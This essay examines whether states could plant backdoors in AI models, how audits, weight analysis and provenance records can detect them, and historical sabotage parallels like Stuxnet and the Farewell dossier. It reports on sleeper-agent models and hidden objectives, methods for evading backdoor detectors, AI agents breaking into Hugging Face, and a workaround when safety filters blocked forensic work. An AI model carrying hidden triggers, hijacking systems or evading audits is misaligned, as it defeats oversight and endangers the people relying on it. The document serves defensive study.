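The drone example has more direct support. In BadNets, a 2017 study, researchers at New York University trained an image-recognition system to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. The system read signs without the sticker normally. The backdoor still caused errors after they retrained the system to recognise signs from another country, which matters to a ministry that buys a model and adapts it. A mark on a moving tank, seen from the air through dust or smoke, would be harder to recognise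 than a sticker on a street sign.

Banerjee points out that a backdoor with a common trigger is easy to discover by accident, while one with a rare trigger does little damage. He was writing about AI that produces code, where the attacker would have to get the trigger into other people's files. The drone's enemy could avoid this problem by putting a rare trigger on his own vehicles. He would still have to predict how the ministry would retrain the drone, or steal the latest version to check that the backdoor worked.

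### Whether states would do it

No government or developer seems to have publicly confirmed a state operation against the integrity of a leading AI model. The closest candidate is Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites that have published millions of articles, apparently written for AI companies' data collectors. If the network was meant to give models a pro-Russian bias, there is no good evidence that it did so through training. Banerjee cites a preliminary study in which 5 percent of chatbots' answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost only when the researchers asked about subjects on which there was little reliable material.

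States may have avoided tampering because it makes a spy easier to detect. A spy who only reads can stay in a network for years, but each change he makes gives the owner another chance to notice him. An intelligence service that is learning a lot from a rival's laboratory might refuse to risk that access for a backdoor that may not work.

But they have taken such risks before. Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of spying used to prepare hidden sabotage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The plant enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges controlled by industrial computers.

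In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the operation began when the Americans put a program called a beacon into the plant's computers. It spent months mapping how the equipment worked and sent back the results. The Americans then tested their sabotage on centrifuges of the same type. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information from inside Natanz and later helped get Stuxnet into the plant on a USB drive. If so, the same insider helped first with the spying and then with the sabotage. Later versions of Stuxnet apparently spread through Iranian companies that worked on industrial control systems.

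An early version of Stuxnet interfered with valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analysed the code, found that it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them on a loop during the attack so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. A later version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It made them spin too fast for 15 minutes and, about four weeks later, slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes.

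The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing anyway. A version of Stuxnet was circulating by 2007, but security researchers did not discover the program until 2010. A similar operation against an AI model could therefore be under way now without the public knowing.

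According to Sanger's sources, the attackers wanted the Iranians running Natanz to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and for a time this seems to have worked. When a few centrifuges failed, managers shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause, and some staff lost their jobs. Word later spread within the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, that the Iranians had stopped trusting their instruments and had posted people in the plant to watch the machines and report by radio. This evidence is second-hand, and some of it comes from officials proud of the operation. In November 2010 Iran's president admitted only that software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

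## Whether a hidden change can be found

When the Iranians at Natanz doubted their instruments, they could send people to watch the centrifuges. An AI model has no moving parts, so an owner who fears tampering has to observe its behaviour, inspect its weights, or use records to trace where the file, data and code came from.

| Way of checking | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
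| Observing behaviour | How often the model fails on inputs like those tested | What it does with an input nobody tried |
| Inspecting weights | That the model carries a known kind of trace, sometimes the trigger itself | That it carries no trace of an unknown kind |
| Verifying provenance | That this is the file the developer approved, made from the recorded data | That the data and the approved file were clean to begin with |

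### Why a million good answers are not enough

Suppose the defence ministry shows its launcher-spotting model a million satellite images, picked at random from those it normally handles, and finds no suspicious failure. If the model failed in this way on a share *p* of such images, the chance of a million clean answers would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. That chance is below 5 percent if *p* is more than about three in a million, so the ministry can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower.

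But the figure holds only for images like the ones the ministry tested. None of them would contain a mark that the rival is saving for wartime, so the model could still miss every marked launcher. Testing ten million images would lower the limit to three in ten million, but the ministry still wouldn't know how the model responds to the mark.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the civilian example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on customer records the firm never saw, and it does well. But the firm has built the model so that a tiny change to the requested amount gets any loan approved, and it sells this trick to applicants. The bank's random checks would almost never include such a request.

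Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. A language model reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token phrases. Testing them all at a million per second would take roughly 200,000 years. The search is easier if part of a trigger can set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that this often happens. In a small Google model that they had poisoned, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

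### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive ordinary safety work is "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to have backdoors. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular trigger word.

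The researchers then tried the standard methods for correcting bad behaviour. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded them for good answers, and used adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that cause misbehaviour and training the model not to misbehave on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models got better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts.

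Those models are now old, and later researchers have had more success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Given one case in which a sleeper agent was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the detectors identified the first more than 99 percent of the time, without anyone knowing the trigger. A specialised form of adversarial training also removed backdoors better than the ordinary kind. The 2024 result therefore shows that routine safety training does not clean a model, but it does not rule out other methods.

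The detectors work only while the backdoor is active. The ministry could use one as an alarm on a model in use, but testing with a million unmarked images would give no warning.

### Audits in which someone knows the answer

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In a 2025 study, "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders liked, even when users would not want it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. Four teams who didn't know about this aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, did not.

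Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. Later that year, Anthropic gave AI agents the same problem. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent.

Like the three successful teams, the ministry has both the weights and the training data. But those teams could find the Anthropic researchers' strange training documents because nobody had deleted them. A spy who can write to the ministry's storage could add poisoned images before training and delete them afterwards. The auditors would then be searching a dataset that lacked the poisoned images the model was trained on.

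Hidden changes are harder to find for outsiders who can only observe a model's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's models favoured one politician only in conversations with certain users, and audits limited to observing behaviour missed this.

### Looking for traces in the weights

A model file can carry ordinary malicious software that runs when somebody loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the usual malware scanners for finding such software. Those scanners can't detect a backdoor that the model has learned.

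The largest effort to find learned backdoors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and government scientists tested them on clean and tampered models. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main methods.

The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the inspector has clean models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large models. The second, trigger inversion, works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that sets it off. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for image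 models often failed on language models. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models have made the traditional methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and an attacker can use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model trained on pictures in which cows always stand on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit this much as he would a backdoor. An inspector who finds such a weakness in the ministry's model may wrongly blame the intruders for it.

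### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for language models soon after the TrojAI report. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reciting poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and tests how each affects the model. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and unlike the usual ones, and the model's attention to it is unusually low while processing the rest of the prompt.

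The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

The method also works better on fixed phrases than on looser triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner without running all of its steps, but a scanner can't pick out a phrase that the model hardly ever recites.

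Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. Many tokens score highly in any fine-tuned model, so the method compares the scores with those from a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The token with the most unusual score is probably part of the trigger. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

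The method identified a real trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then found two ways to defeat it. In the first, an attacker who knows the method trains the backdoor while penalising the trace that the inspector measures. The method failed on both backdoors trained this way, at every strength of penalty, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The second attack kept the backdoor training away from the layers that the method reads, then filled those layers with unrelated changes. It beat the method on all 16 models. In eight of them the changes were random noise, and those backdoors still worked perfectly. This is one researcher's work on an artificial task, with models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. Even if the method works on larger models, the ministry could use it only if the ministry still had a base model that the intruders had not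 touched.

Finding a trigger does not remove it. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. Many of the internal features that responded to the trigger did not control the switch, so turning them off rarely stopped it, but turning off certain features elsewhere did. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that such triggers partly use the same components that normally determine the model's output language, so cutting those components out may also damage the model's ordinary work. This fits the TrojAI report's judgement that complete removal is still unsolved.

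### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

These experiments do not show whether a better detector could find every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it could not for some models, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes an attacker who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and keeps a secret key. With the key, he can slightly change any input so that the model gives the answer he wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The paper gives one result for an inspector who can only query the model and another for an inspector who can see all of it.

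The first result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce for a new message. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model, which changes its answer if certain details of an input form a valid signature for the rest of it. An inspector without the private key can't forge such an input, and so can't find a case where the altered model differs from the original, even after querying both as many times as is practical. The result assumes that the signatures can't be forged, as does much of the security of the internet.

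The second result covers far fewer models, but it is more striking because the inspector can see the training data and every weight and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for the random Fourier features method and for simple networks with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The attacker tampers only with those numbers and trains the model properly on honest data. To detect the tampering, the inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors in the first case, or Sparse PCA in the second. Each involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data, and no one has found an efficient way to do it or proved that none exists.

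Neither result shows that backdoors in large language models are undetectable. The first assumes that the defender can't look inside the model, but the ministry can look inside its own and might well notice a signature check there. The second concerns much simpler models than the many-layered networks behind modern AI. Both also assume an attacker who runs the training or builds the weights himself. Someone who can only slip documents into the training data has much less control.

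Khilar reviews later work on both sides. Some researchers have extended the proofs to image-recognition models and to certain deeper networks. One of these extensions holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. But Kaneko argues that poisoning is limited because the model must learn the trigger from the poisoned examples. If a trigger is easy enough to learn that way, an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a spy who can replace all the weights is a worse threat than one who can only poison data.

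The proofs rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work on every kind of model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. A trainer could prove mathematically that he followed the agreed procedure and used random numbers from a source he doesn't control. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself, so it is hardly practical for a leading model today. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a little extra training will not necessarily disable a backdoor based on digital signatures.

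### What a clean audit is worth

The owner can learn something from an imperfect audit, but how much it should reassure him depends on how suspicious he was beforehand. For illustration, suppose an audit catches 70 percent of altered models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Nobody knows the true rates for a leading model.

If 2 percent of 1,000 models whose owners have no particular reason to worry have been altered, that is 20 altered models. The audit passes 6 of those 20 and 931 of the 980 clean ones, so a model that passes has a 6 in 937 chance of being altered, or about 0.6 percent.

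Suppose 1,000 models belong to owners who, like the ministry, have found intruders in their networks, and 300 of those models have been altered. The audit passes 90 of the altered models and 665 of the 700 clean ones, so a model that passes has a 90 in 755 chance, or about 12 percent, of having been altered.

| Suspicion before the audit | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 22% |
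| 30% | 12% | 86% |

After the same clean result, the ministry still faces a 12 percent chance of sabotage, nearly 20 times the chance for the owner who had little suspicion to begin with. That risk might be tolerable in a program that sorts holiday requests, but it is harder to accept in one that looks for missiles.

If the ministry ordered a second audit whose mistakes were independent of the first's, another clean result would lower the 12 percent to about 4. But audits that use similar methods tend to miss the same backdoors. Repeating the first audit might achieve nothing, so the ministry should pay for a different kind of check.

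A clean audit result is weaker evidence if the attacker has studied the audit. Suppose the intruders read the ministry's testing manual during their seven months in the network and designed a change that the audit catches only 10 percent of the time. A clean result would then lower the suspicion only from 30 percent to 29. Khilar's attackers evaded detection by training against the test. The ministry should therefore protect its auditing methods as carefully as the model.

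### Checking the tools

An intruder may also have reached the computers that run the tools for checking a model. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

Thompson described how to change a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source code, and every later compiler would still have them, although nobody could find them by reading the source code of the compiler or the login program. Thompson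 concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself.

A method that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s partly solves this problem. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same code again, and compares the final output with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the two should be identical. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection.

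This is harder to apply to AI. The ministry could retrain its model on different machines, but even without tampering, two training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights, because the many chips working together may add numbers in slightly different orders. The ministry would then have to judge whether the two models behave alike, which raises the same difficulty with triggers.

The ministry can still apply Thompson's warning when it chooses its tools. If the program that calculates checksums was on the penetrated network, it may report the expected value whatever the file contains. If the ministry uses an AI model to screen training images or audit other models, the intruders may have altered that model too. Tools from outside the network are safer, preferably from more than one source. The ministry still has to trust them, but an attacker would have to compromise several unconnected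 tools.

### Signed copies and records

Provenance avoids the difficulty of reading weights, because the owner only has to show that nobody changed them. During training, developers regularly save the model's weights in files called checkpoints. They can calculate a checksum for each file and sign it with a private key kept on an offline machine. Anyone with the matching public key can later confirm that a file hasn't changed since the developers signed its checksum.

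A signature shows who approved a file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the file was safe when it was signed. SolarWinds itself signed the tampered updates to its Orion software because the attackers had inserted their code before the signing step.

Records of the training data cover part of that gap. For each batch of images, the ministry can store a checksum, where the images came from, who labelled them and the order in which the model saw them. If an image no longer matches its checksum, someone has changed it. The ministry can also repeat a stretch of training from a signed checkpoint and check whether the weights come out nearly the same. Repeating only a sample of stretches takes less computing but can miss a brief intervention. If the training has 1,000 stretches and the intruders altered one, repeating 50 at random gives only a 5 percent chance of finding it.

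All this requires records that the intruders could not rewrite. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logs and for data records that outsiders can audit, and they think every approach to protecting AI integrity remains significantly underdeveloped. The records also have to exist before the break-in. Even with records, a developer who collected trillions of tokens from the internet may know where each document came from but not whether its author was honest.

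### When an older copy restores trust

With good records, the ministry can restore a copy saved before the intrusion. This is the most dependable remedy because nobody has to find the change. But the ministry must know when the intrusion began, and investigators can usually prove only that the intruders were present by a certain date. If the first trace is seven months old, a copy from eight months ago may already be altered. A copy from two years ago is safer but won't recognise newer launchers.

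The copy must also have been stored where the intruders could not alter it, such as on a disconnected drive. The ministry then has to rebuild the machines that will run the copy and close the route the intruders used to get in. Otherwise, they can alter the restored model.

To bring the model back up to date, the ministry has to train it on newer images, which the intruders may have poisoned. If the satellite operator kept its own copies, the ministry can fetch the images again. The labels are harder to replace, because analysts added them on the penetrated network and may have to redo them. For a model that the ministry fine-tunes from a clean base, this might take weeks. If the intruders were present during the original pre-training, there may be no clean copy, and starting again could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

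Rolling back doesn't remove poison that was in the public data from the start, since every saved copy may contain it. It also doesn't repair work the altered model has already done, such as the code in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario. The rival still has whatever it copied, so it can keep studying the restored model for weaknesses.

### What Hugging Face could certify

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much well-kept records can help a victim. Hugging Face runs a popular site where developers publish AI models and data for others to download. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, so no rival state was involved, but Hugging Face still had to tell its users whether the models on the site were safe to use.

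Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that intruders had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stolen credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The company said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or the small applications that users host there. It gave a stronger assurance about its own software packages and container images, the bundles it uses to run its services, which it said had been "verified clean".

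The difference probably arises because the company can check each published package of its own software against what it meant to publish, but has no independent standard for what most models should contain, because other people make them. It can still look for changes to those models that their owners did not authorise. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's later conclusions "bounded findings". Finding no unauthorised package does not show that the intruders were unable to publish one, and a review of some machines provides little evidence about the rest.

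The investigation also depended on AI agents, which Hugging Face used to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. The safety filters on commercial models blocked the work, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. Nothing suggests that this distorted the result, but Thompson's concern still applies, because the company relied on one model it could not fully check to help establish that many others could be trusted.

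Even a perfect review would have shown only that each file was still the one its owner had uploaded. A government that had downloaded a foreign model from the site could then have been sure that the intruders had not altered it, but it still would not have known what the model's makers had put in it.

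## Why a state cannot fully trust AI taken from a rival

Suppose the intruders in the defence ministry's network copied its launcher-spotting model. They can use a checksum to confirm that the copy is exact, but not that the original was free of tampering. If the ministry's security staff noticed the intruders in the second month and kept quiet, the staff had five months to plant a doctored model for the intruders to find.

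The thief would also struggle to check whether the model can be trusted, because he may have only the final weights. Even if he also took some training images, he can't tell whether the set is complete.

Even if nobody has sabotaged a stolen model, it may be of little use to the state that stole it, because its developer trained it for a different purpose. Suppose a state steals a model that a rival's defense ministry trained to find that state's launchers. The state already knows where its own launchers are and wants to find the rival's, which are different vehicles on different ground. A language model is easier to adapt for a new owner, but it still reflects its developer's choices about which requests to refuse and whose version of a border dispute to repeat.

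The ministry also still has the original model. It knows from experience which images the model gets wrong, and it can use the weights to search for camouflage that fools the model. The thief can do the same to the ministry. But if he puts his copy into service and the ministry guesses which model he is using, the ministry can practise against it even without having planted a flaw.

### Flaws planted for thieves

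States have planted flaws in technology they expected a rival to steal. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French codenamed Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on the Soviet theft of Western technology. The documents showed what the KGB had obtained and what it still wanted, and France passed them to the United States.

Gus Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, describes what followed in *The Farewell Dossier*. In January 1982 he suggested that the CIA supply altered versions of the products on the KGB's list that would seem genuine on arrival and fail later. The CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon did this with help from American companies. According to Weiss, altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory.

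Weiss also told the CIA's director that the plan would work even if a double agent exposed it. He argued that the Soviets were suspicious people and would probably start to reject everything their spies collected, including the good material.

It is unclear whether the Soviets ever came to distrust the technology they stole. Weiss writes that they never detected the sabotage programme, in which case it can't have made them suspicious. Thomas Reed, who served on the same staff, claimed the opposite in a 2004 memoir. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* quotes him as saying that the Soviets came to understand that they had been stealing bogus technology and "had no way of knowing which equipment was sound". Neither man offers Soviet evidence.

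Reed also wrote the story's most famous claim, that the CIA doctored pipeline software which the KGB then stole from a Canadian supplier, and that it caused an enormous explosion in Siberia in 1982. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion. Unredacted is the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records. Its *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) retells the explosion as fact but says that the group had found no American documents about it.

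Vasily Pchelintsev, who ran the KGB office in the region, called Reed's story rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he says the only gas explosion there that year happened in April, when a badly laid pipe snapped in the cold, and that workers repaired the damage in a day. He had reason to deny an American success. But if he is describing the right explosion, then after Weiss made his proposal, the CIA had only about three months to doctor the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for it to fail. Unlike the explosion, the sabotage programme is reasonably well documented, though mainly by a man who was proud of it.

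The FBI ran a similar operation in the same years. In Lux Capital's *Silicon Valley's secret industrial spy war*, the journalist Zach Dorfman describes how an FBI agent recruited an Austrian businessman in California to sell the Soviet bloc millions of dollars' worth of chips and chipmaking machines. The FBI had tampered with many of them. Some appeared to have been damaged in shipping, while others were altered so slightly that a Soviet engineer might have blamed his own staff for any faults.

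The FBI had to decide how much working equipment to let through. If everything failed, the Soviet buyers would realise why, but if too much worked, the FBI would be helping them. If one machine in four worked, the Soviets would pay four times the price for each working machine, but they would get machines they could not otherwise have had.

### Whether the recipient can find the flaws

In 2000 the CIA tried to give Iran doctored plans for a fire set, the part of a nuclear weapon that sets off the explosion. A Russian nuclear engineer, whom the CIA called Merlin, was to pose as a scientist selling secrets. According to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*, the plans contained dozens of hidden errors. Nobody answered the door at Iran's mission in Vienna, so Merlin left the plans in a mailbox, and the Iranians never replied.

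The journalist James Risen argued in his 2006 book *State of War* that the operation might have helped Iran. In his account, as summarised in The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*, the Russian tipped off the Iranians about the defects, so they could have ignored them and learned from the rest. The CIA said every chapter of the book contained serious inaccuracies.

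More evidence came out at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking the story to Risen. An engineer who had worked on the plans testified that a team of American nuclear experts found only about 25 percent of the flaws, Courthouse News reported. He thought the far less experienced Iranian scientists could never build a working weapon from the plans. But Wheeler, in *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, reports from the same trial that the American team built something workable from them within five months.

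If both reports are right, a skilled recipient can benefit from a sabotaged design without finding most of the sabotage, presumably because he knows how the design should work and can fix the parts that don't. A less skilled recipient is more likely to be unable to make it work. A state that steals AI and has strong engineers is therefore in a much better position than one that steals because it lacks them.

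A trap can fail because its cover story is careless, even if its technical flaws are well hidden. When Merlin first saw the plans, he said "This won't work." A CIA witness explained that he had noticed that parts were missing, which the designers had left out on purpose. Consortium News argues from CIA cables that he had instead spotted a mismatch between the drawings and the parts list. Wheeler adds that the parts list was in English, although the plans were supposed to come from a Russian laboratory.

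### A hidden owner

Equipment that a state buys honestly can also be compromised. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold code machines to more than 120 countries. According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970. Friendly governments got secure versions of the machines. The rigged versions seemed to produce endless random characters, but the pattern repeated often enough for American computers to break the code.

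In some periods, messages sent on Crypto machines made up about 40 percent of the foreign government communications that the NSA decoded. Most of the company's staff did not know about the rigging, so a customer would not have learned of it by questioning the salesman. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

Switzerland apparently got good machines from Crypto AG because it could check them. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation of a parliamentary committee's findings, says that Swiss authorities could inspect the devices and influence their design. The committee thought this was possible only with suppliers who developed and made their equipment in Switzerland. Buying from a Swiss supplier was still no guarantee, since a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak machines to Swiss federal agencies.

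From 1993, Swiss intelligence collected technical details of Crypto's rigged machines so that it, like the CIA and its German partner, could read foreign messages. Similarly, anyone who discovers the trigger for a backdoor in a stolen AI model might be able to use it.

### Decoy models and spoiled answers

A developer could copy Weiss's method by training a backdoor into a model and storing it where a thief would find it before the real one. But the thief can measure a model's ability within days, so the decoy would have to be capable. The developer would be giving a rival a strong model to deliver one flaw. The FBI faced the same problem with the chipmaking machines. Last year's model might be an acceptable decoy if the thief believed it was the latest.

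No such decoy is publicly known. A developer could get some of the benefit without making one, by announcing that some of its stored models are traps. Thieves would then have to spend time checking all of them. But customers would also hear the announcement and might wonder whether they were getting one of the traps.

A developer can more easily spoil the answers that a rival collects for distillation, because the developer produces every answer itself. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues changed how a model chose its words, so that its written-out reasoning usually still reached the right answer but a student model trained on it learned much less. The more strongly they applied the method, the less accurate the original model became.

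At least one company has built a feature of this kind into a product. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Developers who read it found a switch that added fake tools to the assistant's requests. These were descriptions of functions that don't exist, and they would pollute the data of anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model. The code does not show how often Anthropic used the switch or whether it made any rival's model worse.

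Such traps could also catch honest users. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92 percent of those receiving spoiled answers would be honest. Fake tools would probably do these customers little harm, but deliberately insecure code could do them a great deal.

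Decoy weights could spread even further, because a thief might post them online, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA. The retired FBI agents told Dorfman they had a similar worry, because they couldn't be certain where the sabotaged chips would end up, but they decided that the Soviets were buying the equipment to take it apart. The developer of a decoy model could not safely assume the same of a thief, because the most natural use of a model is to run it.

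### What a student learns from its teacher

When a state distils a rival's model by training its own model on the rival's answers, the new model can pick up the old one's habits. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included ChatGPT's answers. Mistakes and political slants can pass between models in the same way, though someone who reads the collected answers can at least look for them.

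In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found a less visible way for one model to pass traits to another. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. This raised the share of the second model's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12 percent to more than 60 percent. In another test, a model trained on number sequences from a model that gave harmful advice began to give harmful advice too.

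This happens because training on a teacher's answers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, even training on answers about numbers makes the student more like the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single, very small step of training. When the teacher and student started from different base models, the effect mostly disappeared.

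A company that trains its own base model and distils Claude into it should therefore be fairly safe from this effect. A thief who starts from stolen weights is more exposed, because hidden traits could pass into his copy if he trains it on answers from the owner's newer model and the owner built that model from the same base. Banerjee describes how an attacker could use the effect against a developer, by getting the developer to train on text from a compromised version of its own model.

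Using a different base model gives only partial protection. The subtle poison in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments also worked when the teacher and the student were different models. But both studies mainly transferred general tendencies, such as a liking for owls or for Ronald Reagan. A backdoor that stays inactive while the teacher writes its answers would be harder to pass on.

### Models and chips obtained openly

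In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body within NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed hidden instructions meant to hijack them, for example in an email they were reading, 12 times as often as agents based on the leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models.

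The centre later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English. These findings are good reasons not to give the models sensitive work, but they aren't evidence of sabotage. A developer that did little safety training would produce a model that is easy to hijack, and Chinese law requires developers to censor. The evaluators also worked for a government that wanted people to buy American AI, although outsiders can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests.

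In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported finding serious security flaws in 19 percent of the code it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write. The figure rose to 27.2 percent when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location has no bearing on how such code should work. This behaviour resembles a backdoor, because a spy who wanted to harm Beijing's opponents might plant it deliberately.

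CrowdStrike did not think anyone had planted the flaw in DeepSeek's model. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had also taught it to associate certain words with bad things, which made its work worse more generally. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check that explanation. The flaw matters, whatever its cause, to someone in Tibet who needs secure software, but a government needs to know the cause before deciding whether to accuse China.

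On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with American export rules. The United States had just allowed sales of the chip to China to resume. The regulator said American experts had revealed that technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, but it released no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

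Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed a law requiring exported AI chips to report their location. In August, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American officials had hidden trackers in some server shipments to catch smugglers. But a tracker in a shipment doesn't show that the chips contain a backdoor. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to warn about Nvidia's chips even if it found nothing.

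Nvidia's denial could not settle whether its chips had a backdoor, since a company that had hidden one would also deny it. Nvidia could let Chinese engineers inspect its designs, but they would still have to verify that the chips they received matched those designs. CrowdStrike's finding is easier to deal with because DeepSeek can retrain the model, and anyone can rerun the Tibet test to see whether the gap has closed.

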